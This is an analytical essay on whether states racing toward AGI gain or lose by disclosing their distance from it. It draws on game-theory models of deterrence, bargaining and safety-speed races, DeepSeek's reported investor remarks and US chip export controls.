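A laggard that admits it is eighteen months from AGI gives its rival little to fear this year, but the admission may still weaken it. Other states may become more willing to attack or bully it, and it may have to accept worse terms in negotiations. The leader may learn which of the laggard's shortages to make worse, and the laggard may lose investment or prestige at home.

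### Deterrence by doubt

A weak state can sometimes protect itself by letting others suspect it is strong. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this with a big power, A, and a small one, B. Everyone knows A has advanced weapons. B starts with none and secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Only B learns the result. B then chooses whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little. Finally, A chooses whether to attack.

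B does not know how much A wants a war. A may be a dove, which would not attack even an unarmed B; a hawk, which would attack even an armed B; or an opportunist, which would attack only an unarmed B. A does not know whether B has weapons or what sort of government B has. B is probably a normal state, but there is a small chance that it is reckless and might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons, but they cannot tell whether B is reckless.

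An example with invented numbers shows why B might turn the inspectors away. Suppose an opportunist gains 30 points by attacking, whether or not B is armed, but also loses 80 if B is armed. If it leaves an armed B alone, it expects to lose 10. It will then attack if it puts the chance that B is armed below 43 per cent. If inspectors find nothing, that chance falls to zero and the opportunist attacks, so an unarmed B is safer keeping them out.

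An armed B may also refuse inspection, because A might take an open display of weapons as a sign of recklessness. If A expects a reckless B to do it 100 points of harm, it loses 50 points by attacking and 100 by holding back, so it attacks. Since armed states refuse too, a refusal does not reveal that a state is unarmed. Without this fear of looking reckless, every armed state would show its weapons and any state that stayed silent would look weak, which economists call unravelling.

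Baliga and Sjöström find three possible equilibria between a big power, A, and a small one, B. If B's capabilities are always revealed, B is sure to try to arm, because every opportunist would otherwise attack it. If they are never revealed, doubt gives B some of the protection that weapons would, and a normal B may decide not to pay for them. In the third equilibrium, A first sends either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. Only opportunists send the tough message, and B responds by trying to arm. Doves and hawks send the conciliatory one because they have already decided whether to attack and only want B to stay unarmed. Ambiguity can therefore benefit the big power as well as the small one.

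This result does not hold in several cases. If weapons cost so much that B would not try to get them even if its weakness were known, A gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are so cheap that B will almost certainly try anyway, opportunists would prefer inspections. If A had little fear of reckless governments, showing weapons would always make an attack less likely, and unravelling would lead to full disclosure. Ambiguity can also hurt B, because some opportunists will wrongly guess that it is unarmed and attack.

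China resembles the small power that arms regardless. It is already investing heavily in AI, so letting it hide its weakness would not persuade it to spend less. It also has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need rumours of a secret AI model to deter an attack on its territory. Doubt about its AI might still deter smaller hostile acts, such as cyberattacks, but foreigners can download and test most leading Chinese models, so they can only be unsure about what laboratories withhold. Weaker deterrence is probably the least serious of the four losses for Beijing, although it would matter more to a laggard without nuclear weapons.

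### The price of a mutual limit

Suppose the two states negotiate a mutual limit on AI development. Winning the race to AGI is worth 100 points, and each state gives up 4 points to race. The leader can offer concessions in return for the limit, such as chips, market access or a share of AI's benefits. The laggard will not accept less than it expects to gain by racing, and the leader will not concede so much that it would do better by racing.

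| Laggard's chance of catching up and winning | Least the laggard would accept | Most the leader would concede | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 36 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 per cent | 1 | 9 | 5 |

If the leader believes the laggard has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the two might settle on 40 points for the laggard. If the laggard then proves that its chance is only 5 per cent, it can expect about 5 points.

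Silence protects the laggard less than this comparison suggests, because the leader may suspect that a silent laggard is hiding weakness. Suppose the leader can make a single final offer and knows only that the laggard's chance is either 40 or 5 per cent. An offer of 36 would satisfy either kind of laggard and leave the leader with 64. A weak laggard would also accept an offer of 1, leaving the leader with 99, but a strong one would refuse, and the leader would then expect 56 from the race. The leader does better with the low offer unless it is more than about 81 per cent sure that the laggard is strong. If it is less sure than that, a weak laggard gains nothing by staying silent, and a strong one has good reason to prove its strength.

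A weak state does better if it can make the demand itself. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) models a dispute in which one state demands a share of something, and its opponent either accepts or goes to war. An opponent that chooses war can first pay to mobilise, which is worthwhile only against a strong enemy.

Suppose the disputed prize is worth 100 points, each side loses 10 points if they go to war, and the opponent loses another 15 if it mobilises. A weak state would win 30 per cent of wars against an opponent that had not mobilised and 25 per cent against one that had. A strong state would win 80 and 50 per cent. Slantchev's equations then imply that an opponent certain it faces a weak state will concede up to 40 points, while one that sees a 40 per cent chance that the state is strong will concede up to 60. A weak state suspected of being strong would therefore lose 20 points by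 proving its weakness.

A state behind in AI may have other sources of leverage. Proof that China's AI was further behind than Washington thought, for example, would not make America less dependent on Chinese minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026, and that its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip controls. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* says that Washington held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

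### Pressure on a known shortage

A leader that wants to slow a laggard needs to know what is holding the laggard back. If the laggard has plenty of engineers but too few chips, barring its students from foreign universities will achieve little, while cutting off more chips may delay it by months.

In July 2026, a PDF presented as a transcript of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread on the Chinese internet (The Low Down, 2026). It identified a shortage of computing power at DeepSeek. EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*, which relies on the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the main American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. According to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China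 trails US AI* (Li, 2026), he estimated that China's AI industry as a whole was 6 to 18 months behind.

The transcript also contained figures that a foreign government might find more useful than the length of the lag. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* reports Liang's view that training a model as large as the very largest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting those needed for research. Huawei was providing DeepSeek with capacity for about 16,000 accelerators, or 8 per cent of the 200,000, and Liang identified Huawei's manufacturing as the bottleneck. A government that believed these figures would know that restricting Huawei's production further could do more damage than restricting DeepSeek's recruitment.

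The figures warrant caution. Bloomberg had not verified that the transcript was authentic when it published *DeepSeek puts fundraising on hold after founder's remarks go viral*. Liang was also asking investors for money to buy computing power, so he had a reason to blame the gap on a shortage of it. And he was optimistic about Chinese hardware, claiming that Huawei's systems could fully replace Nvidia's at a higher price.

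Other Chinese laboratory heads had already named the same constraint in public. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* describes a January 2026 summit in Beijing. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there that a Chinese company had a less than 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai, also called Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening. Executives at the summit blamed the gap on US export controls and limited computing capacity. American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger.

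Companies, not the Chinese state, made all of these statements. A laboratory head who wants money or chips has reason to stress the shortage, but the government may prefer to look close behind, as China Daily's low estimate of the gap suggests.

The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so it did not learn from Liang that China was short of them. Its later decisions do not follow a simple pattern of officials hearing about weakness and exploiting it. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced another round of restrictions. *Biden unveils last round of AI chip curbs aimed at China, Russia* (Carvajal and Liu, 2025) quotes an official who said the United States was "in a critical window right now, particularly vis-a-vis China". This sounds more like fear of a rival catching up than a wish to exploit one that is far behind.

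Five days after the January 2026 summit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, published a revised policy on licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register text caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume the seller ships to American customers. In May, BIS closed one way around the licences with guidance that required a licence for exports to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

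On November 16, BIS targeted Chinese companies that rent chips abroad with a new rule. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The rule requires licensed chips in any data centre worldwide that offers Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

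The rule targets the shortage Liang had described, but this does not show that his remarks prompted the rule. It came nearly four months later, and reports linked it to a different story. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid allegations involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

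In January 2025, the official quoted above spoke of a critical window. In November 2026, Bessent said China was many years behind in chips. Washington tightened controls both times, so a laggard cannot assume that looking weak will bring relief or that looking strong will prevent further pressure.

### Money and prestige at home

Investors who learn that their country is behind may put their money elsewhere, and ambitious engineers may follow it. A government that has promised its public world leadership in AI may also be embarrassed. Baliga and Sjöström leave prestige out of their model, pointing out that weapons bring prestige only if other people know about them. A government that cared enough about prestige would want to advertise its successes, so others would infer from its silence that it had none.

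DeepSeek's experience gives little support to the idea that admitting a lag drives investors away. Liang reportedly made his remarks to investors during the company's first fundraising round, which raised $7 billion. If the transcript is genuine, those investors heard that DeepSeek was a year or more behind and invested anyway. Liang supplied 40 per cent of the money, according to The Low Down, so the round is weaker evidence of outside confidence than its size suggests.

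DeepSeek suspended a second funding round days after the remarks spread online. Bloomberg reported that the company itself had called off the signing, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports, so the suspension does not appear to be the loss of investors that a laggard should fear. The investors had expected to sign within days and were discussing a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, well above the roughly $50 billion of the first round.

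Tang's warning did not obviously hurt Z.ai either. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) notes that he gave it just after leading the company's Hong Kong listing. By mid-July, the company's market value had risen about ninefold. This shows that investors will back a company whose founder publicly doubts that China is catching up. They may have cared more about Z.ai's position within China, or thought money would help close the gap. Other things also moved the share price, so the rise does not show that the warning helped.

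Admitting a lag might hurt a government more than a company, since a government cannot excuse a national lag as one firm's problem. But it might also use the lag to win support for higher spending. None of these cases tests either possibility, because Beijing has not admitted a lag.

### When it helps to look weak

A laggard may protect itself from attack by proving that it is far from AGI. Burdette and Demelash argue that the most likely attacker is a state defending its monopoly on AGI. If they are right, that state has more to fear from a laggard one month away from AGI than from one two years away. With strong evidence that the laggard is far from AGI, the leader might not find even covert sabotage worthwhile.

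Baliga and Sjöström recognise that a state partway through a weapons programme may invite a pre-emptive strike, although a strike becomes unlikely once the programme is complete. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a state with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to pre-empt it if it is growing strong. Staying ambiguous about its strength can make sense for such a state, depending on how hawkish its enemies are and how good their intelligence is. A laggard whose only serious rival mainly fears the laggard catching up would do better to prove its weakness.

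A distant laggard can also make a better case for a shared slowdown. Suppose inspectors need nine months to discover that one side is cheating. A leader only six months ahead could fall behind before it found out, but one eighteen months ahead would not, as long as the cheating laggard moved no faster than twice the leader's old pace. According to the American broadcaster VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on AI cooperation. A laggard that accepted it was far behind might be easier to negotiate with, though it would have less to offer. It might also gain time if the leader felt less need to hurry.

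The remaining argument for revealing a lag is that it might win relief from export controls. Liang reportedly told investors that he hoped to "buy chips at a reasonable price" so that he would not have to make his own. A Chinese negotiator could use this to argue that controls encourage China to replace American suppliers while doing little for American security. But according to The Straits Times, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" even while stressing China's weakness in chips, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. So a state several months behind may still look threatening to the leader.

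The leader also has to believe the laggard, and strong states sometimes pretend to be weak. Slantchev starts with the Korean War, when China secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea. In late November 1950, the American command estimated there were at most about 70,000. By hiding its strength, China gave up its best chance of deterring the American advance but gained the advantage of surprise.

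In the example above, a strong state could demand 75 points, the most its opponent would ever concede. To make the demand credible, it would have to accept a 43 per cent risk of war against an opponent that had mobilised. It could instead imitate a weak state and take 60 points with no risk of war. Both strategies have the same average payoff, so it sometimes hides its strength. If the lower demand also carried some risk of war, a strong state would have a further reason to hide, because any war would be against an opponent that had not mobilised.

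A Chinese official who says that China is eighteen months behind could be telling the truth or hiding a powerful unreleased model. To convince Washington, Beijing would have to provide evidence that a state close to AGI would find hard to fake. Chip counts are among the easiest things to verify, and a severe shortage would be good evidence that China could not soon train a much larger model. But the counts would also show Washington which supplies to cut.

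## How does knowing the gap change the speed and safety of the race?

A disclosure can also change how a state runs its own AI programme. A laggard that learns it is one month behind may skip safety tests to get ahead, while one that learns it is three years behind may give up. A leader may take more care if it learns that its lead is long, and hurry if it learns that its lead is short. Before disclosing, a state therefore has to guess whether its rival will speed up, slow down or drop out, because rushing carelessly could end in disaster for both.

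Nobody has watched two states race to AGI with and without knowledge of the gap, so the available predictions come from mathematical models.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. It is the probability that the winner's AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

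A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public. For each, they work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

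When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on enmity and on its lead over the second team, Δ:

safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The formula follows from the laggard's options. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the laggard cuts its precautions and overtakes. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4, the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. So 0.4 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake.

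When the rivals are bitter, with an enmity of 1, a leader with a narrow lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. A wide lead of 0.8 lowers the chance to 20 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk.

A lead of 1 equals the time a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If a laboratory could save eight months that way, a four-month lead would count as roughly 0.5. Released Chinese models trail American ones by four to nine months, according to published estimates. Whether that lag is wide or narrow on this scale depends on how much time the laboratories would save by abandoning safety work, which is much harder for an outsider to estimate.

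### Why more information can raise the risk

With two teams, the equilibrium formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |

In both settings, teams that know nothing take full precautions, so information cannot make them safer but can give them a reason to cut corners. In the first row, the lead is less than 1 in three out of four races, so the leader usually gives up some safety if capabilities are public.

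A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also race dangerously if they are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ. Public information is therefore the most dangerous condition in the first row.

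The second row has a different order because the teams are less hostile. A lead of 0.5 is now enough for a team to take full precautions, but only if the team knows it has that lead. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 before it took full precautions, and no team in this setting has more than 1.

States know a good deal about their own programmes, so disclosure looks most like a move from the second condition to the third. But Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that the first condition was realistic, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A government that does not know how far it is from AGI may still be close to the first condition.

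The effect also depends heavily on the actual gap, which an average doesn't show. In the first setting, a leader that knows only its own capability, 1.8, chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If both sides then learn that the laggard's capability is 0.5, the risk falls to zero, but if they learn that it is 1.7, the risk rises to 90 per cent.

### When luck matters

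In that model, a team with the slightest advantage in score is certain to win, which makes every precaution expensive in a close race. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the set-up but have two states compete and add luck. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

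1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 in score gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is at least as safe when states know nothing about capabilities as when each knows only its own. Making both capabilities public can then raise or lower the risk, depending on decisiveness (*m*). In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above that.

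Knowing the gap has two opposing effects on safety. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their safety drastically. The second effect fades as luck becomes more important, because dropping a precaution then improves a state's odds of winning by less. Much of the remaining danger comes from weak states that cut corners without knowing how strong their rival is. With enough luck, such a state can win, and its carelessness then matters. If the information were public, many of these states would learn that the race is not worth running.

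Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how much longer the bomb would take. They conclude that public knowledge is beneficial early in a race and private knowledge is safer in its final stages. If AGI follows this pattern, disclosing the gap would be safest years in advance, when estimates of it are least reliable, and most dangerous near the end, when governments most want to know it.

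The finding that wide gaps are safer has an exception. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wide gap increased risk when enmity was high and reduced it when enmity was low. Presumably a laggard that cannot bear to lose will gamble recklessly if it has no better chance of winning.

A laggard's recklessness may matter even if the laggard loses. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the risk too, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems along the way. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its rival gets part of the benefit. If both states' safety levels affect the risk equally and enmity is 0.9, the safety level of states that know nothing falls by 45 per cent, unless it would otherwise have been capped at the maximum.

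### Hiding a breakthrough

The states in these models do not choose what to reveal, but the firms in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) do. Two firms are racing to finish a product, and each can use an old method or spend time looking for a faster one. A firm that privately finds the faster method can either patent it, which alerts its rival, or keep it secret.

Suppose that, on average, finishing takes 12 months with the old method and two with the new one, but finding the new method takes seven. Both firms start by looking for the new method. If one finds it and says nothing, the other keeps looking and has an 11 per cent chance of finishing first. If the rival hears of the discovery, it realises that time is short, goes back to the old method and has a 14 per cent chance. Announcing the discovery therefore helps the rival to stop wasting effort, even if the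 announcement does not explain how the method works.

A patent can make up for that loss, because its owner can charge the rival for a licence. But Kim and Poggi find that, over part of the range they analyse, firms conceal the method if the prize is large enough and a firm that found the same method independently has a good enough chance of being allowed to keep using it despite the other's patent. Both conditions seem to hold for AGI, since the prize is very large and no court can stop China from using a technique its own researchers discovered. A leader would thus have reason to hide a breakthrough even if it did not fear attack.

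Firms that lose a race can also make something else, and courts enforce their contracts. States have neither of these protections, and they can attack each other. The possibility of attack most weakens the models' most reassuring results. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, bitter rivals face no risk of disaster when the gap between them is more than 1, because the laggard cannot catch up and the leader can be careful. But the laggard ends up with nothing, as it would in a disaster. If it could bomb the leader's data centres, learning about the gap might push it past its attack threshold instead of persuading it to give up.

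Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity levels above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A government might well have that preference if it expected a rival's AGI to end its independence.

### Knowing what the rival is doing

A state may care more about how fast its rival is moving than about where its rival stands. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two states that choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One state reaches AGI first, which is worth *V*₁ to it, and the other arrives second, which is worth *V*₂. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer damage *D*, which stands for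 dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war.

A state that accelerates alone raises its chance of arriving first by 0.5 − *x*. If

(0.5 − *x*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂) > *D*,

the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If the damage is greater than the gain, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable but so is mutual acceleration.

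Suppose arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one state's expected payoff for two levels of damage.

| Damage | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 |

When the damage is 25, a state has no incentive to break a mutual limit. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because the damage will happen anyway and accelerating leaves it with 35 instead of 19. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that restraint depends on each state being able to verify the other's pace.

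In the model, both states have the same information and agree about the prize, the damage and the odds. They are also identical, so neither is ahead, and the model cannot directly show what happens when one reveals the gap. Extending it to unequal states suggests an answer. If a laggard is so far behind that accelerating improves its chance by only 5 percentage points, it gains 0.05 × 80 = 4, which is less than even the smaller damage. The same is true of a leader that is almost certain to win anyway. Knowing that the gap is wide could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

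How close AGI is also affects whether restraint is stable. In a longer version of the game, the states keep their chosen pace over many rounds and earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. With damage of 10, accelerating alone gains a state 6 points when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 0.7 points more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn 6 points more per round. At this level of damage, an announcement that AGI is close would make restraint harder to sustain, even if the gap stayed the same. With damage of 25, the same announcement would make restraint easier to sustain, because the disaster would be closer too.

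Verification also has to be quick. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady, slower rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, keeping pace can be stable even when each firm hides its new models for a long time before releasing them. In the moderate case, long delays make restraint impossible, because a firm that cheats can build too large a lead before its rival finds out. Laboratories keep finished models to themselves for months, which would therefore make a slowdown harder to sustain, as well as distorting estimates of the gap. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply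 to the United States and China.

In the same model, a leader may pause while the laggard catches up, but only if it expects the laggard to stop racing once they are level. In one example, pausing for a rival that never slows down costs the leader about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits, which is enough to make the leader keep racing.

Partial improvements in monitoring can backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide when to stop racing for good, and each suspects the other may be irrational and never stop. If they trust each other moderately, somewhat faster news of a rival's decision can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. If the news arrives even faster, stopping early becomes worthwhile again.

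### The likely response to each disclosure

None of these models covers the case where one state reveals its distance from AGI and the other stays silent. Armstrong and colleagues' case of bitter rivals can still illustrate how the state that receives the disclosure might first respond. The leader has a capability of 1.8, and the laggard has either 0.5 or 1.7. In the middle two rows of the table, only the state that receives the disclosure changes its precautions, so these rows show a first response, not an equilibrium.

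| Who discloses | Wide gap (laggard at 0.5) | Narrow gap (laggard at 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leader wins; 10 per cent risk of disaster | Leader wins; 10 per cent risk |
| Leader only | Laggard cannot catch up; 10 per cent risk | Laggard cuts its precautions and overtakes; about 20 per cent risk |
| Laggard only | Leader takes full precautions; no risk | Leader takes slightly more care and still wins; about 5 per cent risk |
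| Both | Leader takes full precautions; no risk | Leader cuts nearly all its precautions; 90 per cent risk |

If the gap is wide, safety improves only when the leader learns about it, because the leader's precautions determine the risk. The leader's disclosure may still persuade the laggard to stop wasting money on a race it cannot win, but if the laggard's enmity is high enough, it may gamble or attack instead.

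If the gap is narrow, a leader that discloses may lose a race it would have won. The laggard learns that it can take the lead by lowering its safety level from 0.85 to just under 0.8. A leader that foresaw this would cut its own precautions before disclosing, and the laggard might then cut further. The more the race depends on luck, the less either state would gain by cutting precautions.

A laggard that reveals a narrow gap does less harm at first, because the leader learns that it can take a little more care over safety and still win. This lasts only while the laggard doesn't know how close it is. If the laggard has seen good estimates of the leader's progress, or guesses the gap from how the leader reacts, both states know they are nearly level and the danger approaches that in the last row.

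## Which state has reason to disclose first?

A state can refuse to reveal how close it is to AGI, but its rival may assume that only a state with something to hide would keep quiet. Silence can then provoke the attack that the state hoped to avoid. Whether either state should disclose first therefore depends partly on what happens to a state that reveals nothing.

### When silence gives a state away

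Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling apples by the box. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie. If it says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If it says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to give the true number, even when it is low.

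Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

This unravelling depends on claims being easy to check, as a count of apples is. Grossman points out that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is hard to verify, partly because nobody has defined "best". A government's claim to be twelve months from AGI has the same problem. The number of chips it has is much easier to check.

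The audience must also know that the other side has the information. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom admits is an extreme assumption. No government could verify such a statement from a rival whose companies keep unreleased models.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, much as DeepSeek selected benchmarks on which its V4 Pro looked level with American models. Milgrom's buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported, so the selection does not fool him. Real audiences may be more trusting. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies' earnings forecasts, finds in its model that companies have less reason to disclose if investors take silence as better news than it is. A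 government whose analysts make the same mistake should also expect to learn less from its rivals.

Grossman suggests that a full warranty can substitute for proof when a buyer cannot easily check how well a car is built but will notice if it breaks down. A state might similarly promise to pay compensation if it reached AGI sooner than it had claimed. But a court would have to enforce that promise, and a state that had just reached AGI might ignore the court.

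Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its business. One explanation is that a manager may have no forecast. Investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and ignorance is hard to prove, so they do not assume that every silent manager has the worst possible news. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, adds that a manager with fairly good news may also stay silent if disclosure is costly.

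Both explanations apply to states, since a government may not know how close its own companies are to AGI, or may be unable to prove how close they are without revealing their techniques.

### A state in one of three positions

An example with invented numbers shows how much protection silence can give. A state may be near AGI, midway or far from it. The state knows its position but its rival does not, and the rival starts with these probabilities:

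| Position | Probability | What the state loses if the rival learns its position |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.30 | 50, because the rival attacks |
| Midway | 0.35 | 0, because the rival leaves it alone |
| Far | 0.35 | 10, because the rival coerces it as a weak state |

The rival attacks a silent state if it thinks the chance that the state is near AGI is above the attack threshold, q*, and otherwise leaves it alone. The threshold depends on what the rival would lose and gain by attacking. A midway or far state can prove its position. In this example, a state wants its rival to think it is midway, unlike the seller of apples, who always wants buyers to think there are more apples.

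Let q* be 0.4. If states in all three positions keep silent, the rival learns nothing and still puts the chance that any of them is near AGI at 0.30. It attacks nobody. Now suppose that midway states disclose, perhaps because their governments want credit at home for their progress. A state that is still silent must be either near or far, so the chance that it is near rises to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 0.46.

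The rival will now attack any silent state. A state far from AGI would rather lose 10 points to coercion than 50 to an attack, so it discloses as well. Only states close to AGI stay silent, so the rival knows that any silent state is close.

The midway state started this process but neither gained nor lost by it, since the rival would have left it alone anyway. Even a small benefit at home would therefore be enough to make it disclose, which leaves the other two worse off. A government that did not yet know its own position would expect to lose 0.30 × 50 + 0.35 × 10 = 18.5 points if everyone disclosed and nothing if everyone kept quiet. It would welcome an understanding that nobody discloses, but might break it if it discovered that it was midway.

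The result changes with the attack threshold.

| Attack threshold (q*) | If everyone is silent | If midway states disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The rival attacks, so midway and far states have to disclose | Far states disclose too, which exposes near states |
| 0.4 | No attack | Far states disclose too, which exposes near states |
| 0.6 | No attack | No attack; far states stay silent and near states stay hidden |

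At a threshold of 0.1, silence protects no state, because the rival's initial estimate of 0.30 is above it. But a threshold that low fits covert sabotage better than bombing, and a sabotaged state might lose much less than 50 points. If the loss were only 5, a state far from AGI would accept it rather than lose 10 by admitting weakness.

With a threshold of 0.6, midway states can disclose without endangering anyone, because 0.46 is still below it. Even then, silence is not completely safe. If far states expected the rival to attack every silent state, they would disclose to save themselves, so only near states would be silent and the rival's suspicion would be correct.

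Missing proof, the problem Dye raised, can make silence safer. Suppose q* is 0.4 again, but only some of the midway and far states can prove their positions. If fewer than about 36 per cent can, the rival has no good reason to attack a silent state, even if every state with proof discloses, because too many of the silent states are midway or far. If 80 per cent can prove their positions and all of them disclose, the chance that a silent state is near AGI rises to 0.30 / 0.44, or 68 per cent, and the rival attacks. About a third of the silent states it attacks are midway or far but had no proof.

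The example also assumes that near states cannot pass themselves off as midway ones. But a state near AGI could show inspectors last year's model and hide the new one. If half of all near states managed this, a state with evidence of being midway would still have a 0.30 chance of being near, the same as the rival's estimate before any disclosure. Disclosure protects a midway state only if inspectors can rule out a better, hidden model.

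### The case for the leader

A leader has most reason to disclose first if its rival overestimates how close the leader is to AGI. If the rival mistakes a midway leader for a near one, good evidence of the leader's true position can stop the rival from attacking, as an earlier example showed.

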